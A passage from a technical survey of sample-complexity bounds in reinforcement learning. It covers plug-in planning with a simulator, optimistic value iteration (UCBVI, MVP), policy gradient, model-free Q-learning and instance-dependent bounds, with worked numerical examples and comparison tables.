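As with ORLC, the cancellation is reliable for V* but not for the value of a policy derived from the same samples. It is therefore enough to estimate Q*, but not to bound the loss of the returned policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues bounded the effect of the difference between the two values using the total absolute difference in the frequencies. This brings back the factor S, as a burn-in. Their proof requires

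n ≥ 8γ²S · log(4SA/δ) / (1−γ)².

With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this is about 670,000 samples per state-action pair, even if a rough policy is good enough.

Later work removed the burn-in, as Chen and colleagues describe. In 2020, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang introduced a leave-one-out argument. To analyse the samples from a state s, they replace s in the empirical MDP with a state that the agent cannot leave and that has a fixed value u. The optimal values in this altered MDP do not depend on the samples from s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to them. If u equals the value of s in the empirical MDP, the two MDPs have the same optimal values. Nobody knows this u in advance, so the proof covers a fine grid of possible values, at least one of which is close enough.

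Their bound holds for ε up to 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. Li, Wei, Chi and Chen extended the range to the maximum value of 100, but they added small random amounts to the rewards before planning. When ε is near that maximum, the learner has only about 1/(1−γ) samples per state-action pair, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to Chen and colleagues, no learner with fewer samples can do better than a random guess.

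### Two points instead of a grid

The grid leaves a trace in the bound. Because the union bound has to cover every grid point, 1/(1−γ) or 1/ε appears inside the logarithm. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, eliminated this dependence. They had already shown in 2025 that the random changes to the rewards are unnecessary. Their new theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy within 1/((1−γ)n) of optimal in the empirical MDP has a true loss of at most

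37 · √( log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³n) )

from every state. For any ε up to 1/(1−γ), it is therefore enough to draw

n = 37² · log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples per state-action pair, rounded up. The estimate of Q* is then also accurate to within ε.

The proof starts with a pair (s,a) that the best policy in the empirical MDP uses. As before, it gives s a fixed value u. Let V_u be the resulting optimal values, and define the residual

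φ(u) = (u − r(s,a))/γ − Σ P(s′|s,a) · V_u(s′).

The residual is zero if u satisfies the Bellman equation for (s,a) with the true probabilities. Let φ̂ be the same function with the observed frequencies P̂, and let û be the value of s in the empirical MDP. Then φ̂(û) = 0, and V_û is the optimal value function V̂* of the empirical MDP. It follows that

φ(û) = φ(û) − φ̂(û) = Σ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) · V̂*(s′).

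The right-hand side is the error caused by the samples from (s,a), so it is enough to show that φ(û) is small.

Raising u by 1 raises the first term of the residual by 1/γ, which is more than 1, and the sum by at most 1, so φ and φ̂ are both strictly increasing. Zurek and Chen choose two points at which φ equals −B and B, where B is roughly the error that Bernstein's inequality allows. Neither point depends on the samples from (s,a), so the inequality applies at both. With high probability, φ̂ is at most zero at the lower point and at least zero at the upper one, so û lies between them. Since φ is increasing, φ(û) lies between −B and B. If the policy does not use the pair, deleting the action leaves V̂* unchanged, and Bernstein's inequality applies directly. The number of points per pair no longer grows with the horizon or the accuracy.

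Zurek and Chen also prove that every non-adaptive method needs a number of samples of the same order in the worst case, which settles the non-adaptive rate up to constants. For learners that choose each query based on earlier answers, the best known lower bound contains log(1/δ) instead of log(SA/δ). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had claimed the stronger bound, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof. For example, it assumes that the estimate for one state-action pair can be made without samples from the others, although the pairs in the constructed environments share an unknown parameter. Adaptive queries may therefore still reduce the number of samples needed, but by at most a logarithmic factor.

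### Sixteen million samples or twelve thousand?

In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, let γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which allows the policy to lose up to a tenth of the maximum value. The logarithm is then 11.8 and (1−γ)³ is 0.001. Without the factor 37² = 1,369, the formula gives about 12,000 samples per pair. The guarantee covers only the number with the factor included, which is about 16 million per pair, or 6.4 billion in total.

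The crude bound over all policies also has a proven constant, and for this problem it requires only 2.4 million samples per pair. The table compares the samples per pair for this problem and two larger ones, with A, ε and δ unchanged.

| | S = 100, γ = 0.9 | S = 10,000, γ = 0.9 | S = 100, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurek and Chen's theorem | 16 million | 22 million | 16 billion |
| The same formula without 37² | 12,000 | 16,000 | 12 million |
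| Crude bound over all policies | 2.4 million | 225 million | 29 billion |

The order of a bound describes how the requirement grows with the problem, not how many samples a particular problem needs. For a small problem, a bound of worse order can be the better one. The theorem and Zurek and Chen's lower bound match up to constants, but they still leave the worst-case requirement uncertain by a factor of more than 100 million. For the problem in the first column, the lower bound applies only to losses up to about 0.185. At that accuracy, it shows that at least 3 samples per pair are necessary on average, while the theorem shows that 470 million are sufficient.

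For the recycling robot, the theorem requires 9.8 million samples per pair at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, although ten simulated searches were already ample. For a real simulator, the theorem is therefore useful as a guide to how n scales. A certificate computed from the data is a better way to decide when to stop sampling.

### Reaching the optimal order without a model

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy directly instead of planning in a model. Natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, influenced widely used algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) studies the method in episodes of H steps, with a simulator and known rewards. The transition probabilities may change from step to step.

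When the transition probabilities can differ from step to step, there are SAH combinations of state, action and step. Each needs on the order of H³/ε² samples, for a total of order SAH⁴/ε². This is a factor of H more than if all steps shared the same probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that the plug-in method achieves this order. The leave-one-out argument is unnecessary here because planning runs backwards from the last step, so the values used at any step depend only on samples from later steps.

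Barua and Khodadadian start with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, and improve it in backward sweeps. At each step of the episode, the algorithm draws fresh next states for every state and action, averages their estimated values and adds the reward to get an estimate Q̂ of each action's value. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(η·Q̂), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The algorithm stores order SAH numbers, whereas a full model has about S²AH.

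In one version, both η and the number of samples per pair double with each sweep. This version needs fewer than 1,764 · SAH⁴ · log(2SA)/ε² samples to reduce the expected loss of the final policy to ε. Barua and Khodadadian also prove that no method can guarantee this with fewer than order SAH⁴/ε² samples, even with adaptive queries and unlimited memory. Klein and colleagues had earlier given a bound of order S⁸H⁴¹/(δ¹⁰ε⁸) for a policy gradient method in this setting.

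This guarantee is weaker than Zurek and Chen's because it bounds only the expected loss, and only for one distribution of starting states. By Markov's inequality, as in the conversion from regret, 400 times as many samples are enough to keep the loss to at most ε with probability 95 per cent.

If ε is fixed in advance, a single sweep with a large step size η is enough. For H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 1, η is about 28, so an action whose estimated value is higher by 0.2 becomes about 250 times as likely as the alternative. This is almost planning backwards and always taking the action that looks best, so it reveals little about gradual policy improvement. Another version, whose step size starts small and decreases linearly, reveals more. It draws only two samples per pair in each sweep and, in the same example, reaches the required accuracy after about 330,000 sweeps.

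## How many episodes are needed

A learner without a simulator begins each episode in a starting state and sees only the states that its own actions lead to. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that order SAH³/ε² episodes are still enough to find an ε-optimal policy, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this order in the worst case. The result covers finite MDPs whose transition probabilities may differ between steps of the episode, and it holds for every ε up to the maximum value H. With S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps and ε = 1, the formula gives 400,000 episodes.

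Each episode has H steps, so the agent takes order SAH⁴/ε² steps in total, which is also the order that a learner with a generative model needs. Having to explore therefore increases the number of steps needed in the worst case by at most a logarithmic factor. This is possible because the guarantee covers only the loss averaged over starting states, so the agent doesn't have to learn what to do in states it can hardly ever reach.

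### Optimistic value iteration

The algorithm that achieves this is a descendant of UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Osband and Munos introduced in 2017. UCBVI was the first algorithm whose regret has the best possible order once the number of episodes is large enough. Like MBIE-EB, it plans with observed frequencies and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The version in Chen and colleagues assumes known rewards and works as follows:

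1. For every combination of state, action and step number, UCBVI counts the visits and the next states that followed. The observed frequencies P̂ serve as transition probabilities.
2. Starting from the last step and moving backwards, it computes an optimistic value for every combination:

   Q_h(s,a) = min{ r_h(s,a) + Σ P̂_h(s′|s,a) · V_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s,a), H }.

Here V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest optimistic value of any action in s′ at the next step, and it is zero after the last step.
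3. It plays one episode, always taking the action with the highest Q_h.
4. It adds the new data to its counts and returns to step 2.

The bonus b must be at least as large as the error in the estimated average value of the next state. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bonus of order H/√n after n visits. Bernstein's inequality gives order σ̂/√n + H/n, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the next state's value under the observed frequencies. With H = 10, 400 visits, and σ̂ = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the Hoeffding bonus is 0.5 and the Bernstein bonus is 0.075. With the smaller bonus, the agent stops choosing a poor action much sooner.

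However, a bonus based on the variance can interfere with optimism. In the backward sweep, overestimates at one step should produce overestimates at the step before. Suppose an action has led equally often to two states with estimated values of 0 and 10. If the first estimate rises to 2, the average rises by 1, but σ̂ falls from 5 to 4. After only a few visits, the bonus can fall by more than the average rises. The H/n term makes up for this if its constant is large enough, because it outweighs the other term when n is small. This form of the bonus comes from a later algorithm, MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation), which is named for the fact that raising an estimate never lowers the sum of the average and the bonus.

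### From bonuses to H³

Optimism turns the regret into a sum of bonuses. The optimistic value of the starting state is at least V*, so the loss in an episode is at most the gap between that optimistic value and what the policy really achieves. The gap consists of the bonuses along the agent's path and of estimation errors, which the bonuses are large enough to cover. Apart from smaller terms, the regret after K episodes is therefore of the order of the sum of σ/√n over all KH steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

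Σ σ/√n ≤ √(Σ 1/n) · √(Σ σ²).

In the first factor, the visits to one combination of state, action and step contribute roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows only logarithmically with the number of visits. All SAH combinations together therefore contribute order SAH, up to a logarithmic factor.

For the second factor, the variances at the individual steps add up to the variance of the total reward, as in the discounted case. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H² per episode, and K episodes contribute at most KH². The regret is then of order

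√(SAH · KH²) = √(SAH³K).

By the conversion described earlier, a policy picked at random from the K policies has an expected loss of order ε once K reaches SAH³/ε². If the proof had bounded the variance at each step by H², the second sum would have been KH³ and the required K would have been SAH⁴/ε², or 4 million episodes in the example.

### Burn-in

The smaller terms are not small at first. The bound for UCBVI is √(SAH³K) + S²AH³, which translates into

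SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε

episodes. The second term does not matter for very small ε, because it grows only with 1/ε. Until then it dominates, and the data the agent must collect before the optimal rate takes effect are the burn-in. The table shows both terms for 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, along with the extra terms for two later algorithms, without constants and logarithms.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
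|---|---|---|---|
| Main term, SAH³/ε² | 400,000 | 40 million | 4 billion |
| Extra term for UCBVI, S²AH³/ε | 40 million | 400 million | 4 billion |
| Extra term for MVP in its first analysis, S²AH²/ε | 4 million | 40 million | 400 million |
| Extra term for UCBMQ, SAH⁴/ε | 4 million | 40 million | 400 million |

At ε = 1, the extra term for UCBVI is 100 times the main term, so the guarantee requires 40 million episodes instead of 400,000. The optimal rate is therefore irrelevant to anyone who can accept a loss of 1. The two terms are equal at ε = 1/S, which is 0.01 here, or a thousandth of the maximum value. That accuracy takes billions of episodes even without the extra term.

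The extra term arises because UCBVI computes the frequencies P̂ and the values V_{h+1} from overlapping data. As in the early analysis of the plug-in method, the standard proof replaces V_{h+1} with V*, and bounding the effect of the difference introduces another factor of S. The difference can be large early on, when the optimistic values may be close to H everywhere, but it stops mattering as V_{h+1} approaches V*.

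MVP and UCBMQ, both from 2021, reduced the burn-in. MVP still had the factor S², which UCBMQ replaced with a higher power of H. In the example, both reach the optimal rate only after about 40 million episodes. No method can guarantee much in the worst case below about 4,000 episodes. The best possible regret between these two numbers was unknown.

### Updating the model less often

Zhang and colleagues closed this gap with a modified version of MVP. It uses the backward sweep and bonus described above, and differs from UCBVI mainly in when it updates its model. UCBVI recomputes everything after each episode. MVP waits until the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step reaches a power of two. It then re-estimates the transition probabilities for that combination, repeats the backward sweep and switches to the new policy. In 400,000 episodes, it updates the estimates for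 each combination at most 19 times.

The modified version also discards data. When a combination reaches its 1,024th visit, the new estimate uses only visits 513 to 1,024, whereas the original MVP used all 1,024. The estimate is not updated again until the 2,048th visit, and just before then it uses only a quarter of the available data. Discarding data changes the number of episodes only by a constant factor and makes the proof easier.

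The proof starts from the fact that the frequencies at step h depend only on which states followed step h, while the backward sweep computes V_{h+1} only from data on later steps. These frequencies and V_{h+1} would be independent if the agent had fixed all its visits in advance. But what happened at step h influenced the agent's later policies, and therefore how often it visited each state at later steps.

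To deal with this, the proof treats the timing of the updates as fixed. Zhang and colleagues define a profile as a complete record of which batch of data the algorithm uses for each combination in each episode. They imagine that a simulator draws K next states for every combination before learning starts, and that the agent uses them up one by one. For a given profile, each batch is then a fixed part of this supply, so the frequencies at step h are independent of V_{h+1} and a Bernstein-type inequality applies. Because the profile is not known in advance, the proof takes a union bound over all possible profiles.

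A union bound costs the logarithm of the number of cases. If the algorithm updated after every episode, the number of possible visit records would grow exponentially with K. Its logarithm would be proportional to K, and the resulting bound would be no better than the trivial one, a loss of H in every episode. With updates only at powers of two, the number of profiles is at most

(4SAHK)^(SAH·log₂K + 1),

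whose logarithm is of order SAH, apart from logarithmic factors. The estimation errors then add up to order √(SAH · KH²), the same as the bonuses. The proof never has to compare V_{h+1} with V*, so the extra factor of S does not arise.

The result is a regret of order √(SAH³K) or HK, whichever is smaller, for every number of episodes K. The claim that there is no burn-in refers to this order and ignores logarithmic factors, which are large here. In the proof, the number under the square root also contains the factor

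4000 · (log₂K)³ · log(3SAH) · log(1/δ′),

where δ′ is δ divided by 200SAH²K². For the example with δ = 0.05, this makes the bound worse than the trivial one until K exceeds 10^15. The theorem therefore doesn't promise that 400,000 episodes are enough in the example.

It also doesn't show that UCBVI is worse. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has proved a lower bound for UCBVI itself, so its burn-in may come from the proof rather than the algorithm. In any case, MVP has a practical advantage because it keeps the same policy for long stretches. This helps when each policy change takes a lot of work, for example if a hospital would have to approve every new version of a treatment plan.

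### A small difference in the risk of falling

The lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on SAH³/ε². Chen and colleagues derive it from an environment with two states, which one can picture as walking on a ledge and lying below it. Each episode starts on the ledge, where every action earns a reward of 1. An agent that falls earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

At each step of an H-step episode, most actions cause a fall with probability 1/H, so an agent has at least a 1 in 4 chance of staying up for the whole episode. One action is slightly safer and causes a fall with probability 1/H − ε₀/H². For example, with H = 10 and ε₀ = 1, the safest action causes a fall with probability 0.09 instead of 0.10. The safest action may differ from step to step, so the agent has to learn it separately for each step.

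An agent that falls loses the rest of the episode, which is of order H steps on average. Choosing a riskier action raises the probability of a fall by ε₀/H², so the expected loss is about ε₀/H. An agent that makes this mistake on most steps loses order ε₀ in total. To be near-optimal for ε well below ε₀, an agent has to find the safest action on most steps.

How many trials does this take? The outcome of one trial, fall or no fall, has a variance of about 1/H. After n trials of an action, the estimated probability has a standard error of about √(1/(Hn)). This is as small as the difference ε₀/H² when

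n = (1/H) / (ε₀/H²)² = H³/ε₀².

In the example, that is 1,000 trials per action, or 4,000 for all four actions. The agent can investigate all ten steps in parallel, but each episode provides at most one trial per step, so it needs at least 4,000 episodes.

This calculation makes the result plausible but does not prove it, because an agent might do better by spreading its trials unevenly. To rule this out, the proof gives action 1 a slightly lower risk than the ordinary actions, 1/H − ε₀/(2H²), in every environment. Action 1 is therefore best unless another action has an even lower risk. An environment in which action 7 is best, for example, differs from one in which action 1 is best only in the risk of action 7. An agent that has rarely tried action 7 cannot tell them apart, and it cannot try every action often. Chen and colleagues show that, for up to AH³/(18ε₀²) trials, the agent still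 picks a wrong action with probability at least 1/3, averaged over the possible environments. This bound holds at each trial separately, so it also limits how good a policy the agent can return at the end.

The last step is to account for the number of states. An environment with S states can contain S/2 separate ledges, each with its own safest actions, and each episode starts on one of them at random. The agent learns nothing about one ledge from experience on another. With 100 states there are 50 ledges, and learning all of them takes about 50 · 4,000 = 200,000 episodes. In general, it takes about SAH³/(2ε₀²) episodes, which is the same order as the upper bound.

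The constants again make a large difference. With the constants from the proof, the theorem shows that an agent needs at least about 60 episodes to bring its average loss below 0.01 in an environment of this size. Without them, the formula gives 4 billion episodes.

### How the number grows

The upper and lower bounds have the same order, so the formula is a reliable guide to what increases the number of episodes needed in the worst case. The table starts from the example and changes one quantity at a time.

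| | ε stays at 1 | ε stays at 10% of H |
|---|---|---|
| 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Twice as many states or actions | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Twice as many steps | 3.2 million | 800,000 |
| Half the error (0.5, or 5% of H) | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |

Doubling S or A doubles the number of episodes, and halving ε quadruples it. Doubling H multiplies it by eight if ε is a fixed amount, but only by two if ε is a fixed share of H. Most of the growth with H in the first column therefore occurs because a fixed ε is a stricter requirement for longer episodes. Since each episode also has twice as many steps when H doubles, the total number of steps grows by a factor of 16 in the first column and four in the second.

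The factor of two that remains in the second column arises because each step has its own transition table. Writing ε as ηH turns the formula into SAH/η². Each combination of state, action and step needs order H/η² samples if all are equally hard to learn, and an episode provides only one sample at each step. If all steps shared one table, an episode would provide H samples for it.

### The same rules at every step

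*Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) studies this easier case, in which the transition probabilities do not change during the episode. Its example is software that tutors students for an exam, one student per episode. How students learn may be the same every week, but the best way to teach them depends on how much time is left.

Dann and Brunskill's algorithm, UCFH, adapts Lattimore and Hutter's variant of UCRL to episodes. With high probability, it plays a policy with a loss above ε in at most order S²AH²/ε² episodes. One factor of S can be replaced by the largest number of possible next states after any one action, which is small for a robot that can only move to neighbouring positions. Dann and Brunskill also proved a lower bound of order SAH²/ε², the first for this setting. For the running example, the upper bound is on the order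 of 4 million episodes and the lower bound is on the order of 40,000.

This was a great improvement at the time. Dann and Brunskill report that Auer and Ortner's 2005 algorithm for the same setting had a bound of order S^10·AH^7/ε³, which is 4 · 10^27 episodes in the example. Dann and Brunskill reached H² by arguing that the variances along an episode add up to at most H². Treating the step number as part of the state and applying the bounds then available for discounted problems would have led to at least H⁴.

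The lower bound shows why one power of H is missing. From the starting state, the agent moves to one of many states at random, whatever it does. There it makes a single choice, which leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step or to one that gives nothing. If the best action is more likely to reach the rewarding state by ε/H, choosing it is worth about ε. The outcome is close to a fair coin flip, so detecting the difference takes on the order of (H/ε)² trials. With S states and A actions, this gives on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. On the ledge, the agent faces a new choice at every step, each worth only about ε/H, so the task is harder to learn.

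UCBVI later removed the gap between S² and S for small ε. Its original version is meant for environments with the same rules at every step, and it pools the data from all steps. According to Chen and colleagues, its regret in these environments is optimal once the number of episodes is large enough, which corresponds to order SAH²/ε² episodes. As of November 2026, researchers had proved optimal regret without a burn-in for only one of these standard settings, episodic problems with rules that may change from step to step. The proof for MVP fails when the agent pools its data, because the frequencies it uses at step h then include data from later steps, which also determine V_{h+1}. Fixing the update times therefore no longer makes the frequencies independent of V_{h+1}. Discounted problems have the same difficulty.

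An agent can always use MVP with a separate table for each step, even though the rules stay the same. In the example, this raises the main term from 40,000 to 400,000 but removes the burn-in.

### When the total reward is at most 1

All these formulas assume that the agent can earn up to 1 at every step. In many tasks it earns a single reward at the end, for example for reaching a goal or passing an exam, so the total is at most 1 however long the episode. Dividing all rewards by H produces the same limit and changes the bounds in the same way as stating ε as a share of H. When the total reward is at most 1 and the rules are the same at every step, the main term is SA/ε², which does not depend on H. With 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, this gives 40,000 episodes, whether an episode lasts 10 steps or 10,000.

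Rescaling alone covers only environments where no step gives a reward of more than 1/H. A reward of 1 at one step is a harder case, because the total reward may depend on a single event. Research on "horizon-free" reinforcement learning also deals with this case, and Chen and colleagues describe its aim as regret bounds that hardly grow with H. Although a longer episode offers more opportunities for mistakes, they can reduce the total reward by at most 1, and the longer episode also provides more data about the same transition table.

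If the rules may differ from step to step, the number of episodes needed still grows with the horizon H. Zhang and colleagues cap only the total reward in an episode, at H, and allow the agent to earn all of it in one step. Rescaling their result to a total reward of at most 1 gives order SAH/ε² episodes. The factor H remains because the agent has to learn a separate table for each of the H steps.

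### Learning without a stored model

UCBVI and MVP store a transition table for every step. In the example, the tables have S²AH = 400,000 entries, and with 10,000 states they would have 4 billion. A model-free method stores only order SAH numbers, which is 4,000 in the example. Chen and colleagues describe one such method, Q-UCB, which Jin and others introduced in 2018. It starts with all values at H and always takes the action with the highest value. After the n-th visit to a combination of state, action and step, it updates only that combination's value:

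Q ← (1 − η) · Q + η · (r + V(s′) + b), where η = (H+1)/(H+n).

Here s′ is the state that followed, V(s′) is its current optimistic value at the next step, and b is a bonus of order √(H³/n).

At the first visit η is 1, so the initial value has no further effect. At the hundredth visit, with H = 10, η is 0.1, whereas a plain average would give the newest observation a weight of only 0.01. Q-UCB, like other forms of Q-learning, therefore relies mainly on recent visits. Under this rule, an error made at one visit has a total weight of 1 + 1/H in all later updates, whereas with a plain average that total would grow without limit. As errors pass back through the H steps of the episode, they grow by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than 2.72.

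The estimate effectively averages over only about one visit in H, so the bonus has to be √H times as large as a Hoeffding bonus in UCBVI. The regret is of order √(SAH⁵K), which corresponds to SAH⁵/ε² episodes. A bonus based on the variance reduces the number of episodes to SAH⁴/ε² when ε is small enough.

Later methods remove the last factor of H by using a fixed reference value function, as UCB-Multistage-Advantage does in the discounted setting. They also need a burn-in to learn this function. The table compares two of these methods, UCB-Adv and Q-EarlySettled-Adv, with Q-UCB and MVP for the example, omitting constants and logarithms.

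| Algorithm | Order of episodes | ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-UCB | SAH⁵/ε² | 4 · 10^7 | 4 · 10^11 |
| UCB-Adv | SAH³/ε² + S^(8/3)·A²H^11/ε^(4/3) | 3 · 10^17 | 2 · 10^20 |
| Q-EarlySettled-Adv | SAH³/ε² + SAH⁶/ε | 4 · 10^8 | 4 · 10^10 |
| MVP (stores a model) | SAH³/ε² | 4 · 10^5 | 4 · 10^9 |

UCB-Adv and Q-EarlySettled-Adv both have the optimal main term, but at ε = 1 their bounds are larger than that of the simpler Q-UCB. Q-EarlySettled-Adv has a smaller bound than Q-UCB only when ε is below about 1/H, and its extra term dominates until ε is below 1/H³, or 0.001 in the example. UCB-Adv would need more than 10^41 episodes to reach its optimal rate. Judging by these bounds, a designer with enough memory for the tables would choose MVP at any accuracy.

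No one yet knows whether a method that stores only order SAH numbers can match MVP for every ε. With a simulator, the natural policy gradient method described earlier reaches the optimal order with this much memory, at least for the expected loss. This suggests that the difficulty comes from combining small memory with exploration. An exploring agent cannot go back for fresh samples whenever its value estimates change, and without a model it has no full record of the old samples from which to recompute those estimates.

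## Easy and hard environments of the same size

For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, the worst-case formula gives 400,000 episodes for every environment. Some environments of that size are far easier. Al-Marjani and colleagues describe one with deterministic transitions in which a single path earns much more than any other, so a few episodes should be enough to find the best policy. The environment mentioned earlier, in which all actions give the same reward, is at the other extreme. An instance-dependent bound differs between these environments because it depends on features of each one as well as on S, A and H.

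### Gaps between actions

The most important of these features is the suboptimality gap of an action,

Δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a),

which is the next-action loss it causes. Its effect is easiest to see in a bandit, an environment with one state and one step per episode, such as a row of buttons that pay out with unknown probabilities. To learn that one button is worse than another by Δ, the agent has to estimate both to within about Δ/2, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² presses of each. Differences smaller than ε don't matter. Apart from constants and a factor log(1/δ), the total is therefore

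Σ min{ 1/Δ(a)², 1/ε² },

as Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, write it. The best button has no gap of its own, so it counts with the gap of the runner-up.

Suppose the best of ten buttons pays out with probability 0.9, the second best with 0.8 and the other eight with 0.4. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case formula A/ε² gives 100,000 presses. The sum gives 100 for each of the two best buttons and 4 for each of the others, or 232 in total. If two buttons tied for best, those two alone would take 20,000 presses.

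The agent doesn't need to know the gaps in advance. It can press all remaining buttons in turn and drop a button once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's.

### The price of a visit

In longer episodes, the agent also has to reach a state before it can try anything there. If its policy takes a given action in a given state with probability w per episode, trying that action there 1/Δ² times requires about 1/(wΔ²) episodes.

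Mistakes in rarely visited states have little effect on the agent's overall performance. If no policy reaches a state with probability above W, a loss of ε/W there lowers the value from the start by at most ε. The agent therefore needs only W²/ε² trials of each action, which takes W/ε² episodes if it can reach the state with probability W. For W = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 episodes per action, whereas estimating each action's value to within 0.1 would take 1,000 episodes.

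Wagenmaker and colleagues combine the two effects. For finding the exact best policy, if the best action is unique everywhere, their measure of difficulty is

Σ over steps h of [ min over π of max over (s,a) of 1/(w(s,a)·Δ(s,a)²) ],

where w(s,a) is the probability that the exploration policy π takes action a in state s at step h, and Δ(s,a) is the gap at that step. For each step, one looks for the exploration policy under which the slowest state-action pair takes the fewest episodes. A version for ε above zero never exceeds SAH³/ε².

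### Why low regret can slow learning down

To learn quickly, an agent may have to choose actions it has already identified as bad. Wagenmaker and colleagues show this in an environment with three states. In the starting state, the better action leads to state 1 with probability 1−p and to state 2 with probability p. The worse action always leads to state 2. The agent must find the best action in each of the two later states.

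Let p be 0.001 and the gap in state 2 be 0.1, so the agent needs about 100 visits to state 2. An algorithm with low regret soon takes the better first action almost every time. It then reaches state 2 only once in 1,000 episodes, so it needs about 100,000 episodes. An agent that deliberately takes the worse first action needs about 100 episodes. It earns less reward while learning, but a guarantee for the returned policy doesn't depend on that reward.

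The earlier conversions from low regret to a single good policy lost efficiency because they made poor use of the regret bound. Here, the agent collects almost no data about state 2, and better analysis can't make up for that. Optimistic algorithms with standard bonuses share this weakness because they have low regret. They include algorithms designed for PAC guarantees, such as ORLC.

The example is less damaging if the agent can accept a small loss. A wrong action in state 2 lowers the value from the start by only 0.1 · 0.001 = 0.0001, so with ε = 0.01 the agent can ignore that state. The conflict becomes serious when ε is small. In a second family of environments, with S states, every low-regret algorithm then needs at least order S·log(1/δ)/ε episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm, MOCA, finds the exact best policy there in a number of episodes that is polynomial in S and does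 not grow as ε shrinks.

MOCA treats every state as a separate bandit and works backwards from the last step. Like E3, it sets rewards for reaching states where it lacks data. In each of these states, it tries an action, follows the policy it has already chosen for the later steps, and averages the total reward, then eliminates actions that are clearly worse. Learning how to reach the states adds only a lower-order term to the bound, but this term is polynomial in S, A and H and may dominate unless ε is small.

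### Deterministic transitions

Even MOCA's measure can overstate the difficulty. Suppose a left door leads to a room where the agent can earn 8, and a right door leads to a room where it can earn at most 3. The right-hand room has two buttons whose average rewards differ by 0.01. Finding the better button takes on the order of 10,000 presses, but the agent doesn't need to find it, because the best policy never enters that room.

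*Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) therefore uses a return gap, which is V* at the start minus the value of the best policy that takes the given action in the given state at the given step. For the two buttons, the return gaps are 5 and 5.01. With deterministic transitions, the return gap equals the sum of the ordinary gaps along the best path through the action, so it is never smaller than the action's own gap.

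In their setting only the rewards are random. The agent knows the transitions, which it could otherwise learn in at most SAH episodes. If rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², any PAC algorithm must on average try each action at least

σ²·log(1/(4δ)) / (4·max(return gap, ε)²)

times at each step where it can occur. There is one exception. If only one state-action pair at some step lies on a near-optimal path, the smallest positive return gap at that step replaces the pair's own if it is larger.

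These minimum visit counts do not directly give the number of episodes, because each episode follows only one path. Suppose an environment has two steps and the agent must try every action 100 times. At the first step it chooses among three actions. Two of them lead to a room with one button, and the third leads to a room with three buttons. The first step requires 300 visits and the second requires 400, but the agent needs 500 episodes. It spends 200 episodes trying the first two actions, all of which end at the single button, and another 300 trying the other three buttons.

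In general, the smallest number of episodes can be found by solving a linear program. Its variables are the number of times the agent takes each action at each step. The constraints require the agent to leave every state as often as it enters it and to take every action at least its minimum number of times. The objective is to minimize the number of departures from the starting state. This is a minimum-flow problem in network theory.

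An agent can't solve the program in advance because it doesn't know the gaps. EPRL, the algorithm of Tirinzoni and colleagues, gets close without solving it. It eliminates an action once the highest plausible value of any remaining path through it is below a value that some other path almost certainly achieves. EPRL alternates between two ways of choosing what to play in each episode. The first, maximum-coverage sampling, follows the path containing the most remaining actions that still need visits. This path may pass through eliminated actions if that is the quickest way to reach the remaining ones. The second plays the candidate policy whose value is most uncertain.

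Always choosing the path with the best immediate coverage takes at most on the order of log H times as many episodes as the ideal plan. When δ is small and there are at least two separate best paths, EPRL matches the lower bound up to a factor of H² and logarithmic terms. It also achieves the worst-case rate for deterministic environments, SAH²/ε².

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared EPRL with the optimistic BPI-UCRL on ten random environments with two states, two actions and three steps. When ε was small relative to the smallest gap, EPRL needed several orders of magnitude fewer episodes, because it could eliminate all the alternatives long before it had estimated any value to within ε. For large ε, BPI-UCRL was up to three times faster. A variant of EPRL that always plays the most uncertain policy often did better than one using maximum coverage, although its proven bound is weaker.

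### Random transitions

With random transitions, a policy visits many states with some probability each, and the bounds compare whole policies. Let p^π(s,a) be the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at a given step, p*(s,a) the same for the best policy, and ρ(s,a) the same for the policy used to explore. Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that finding the exact best policy takes on average at least

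2·log(1/(2.4δ)) · min over ρ of max over π of Σ (p^π(s,a) − p*(s,a))² / (ρ(s,a)·(V* − V^π)²)

episodes, where the sum also runs over steps and π ranges over the policies that are not optimal. They assume normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and that all optimal policies visit the same state-action pairs equally often. The numerator divided by ρ measures the noise in the estimated difference between the two policies' values. Where both policies behave the same way, the noise cancels, so the agent needs no data there. A similar bound holds for ε above zero as δ goes to zero.

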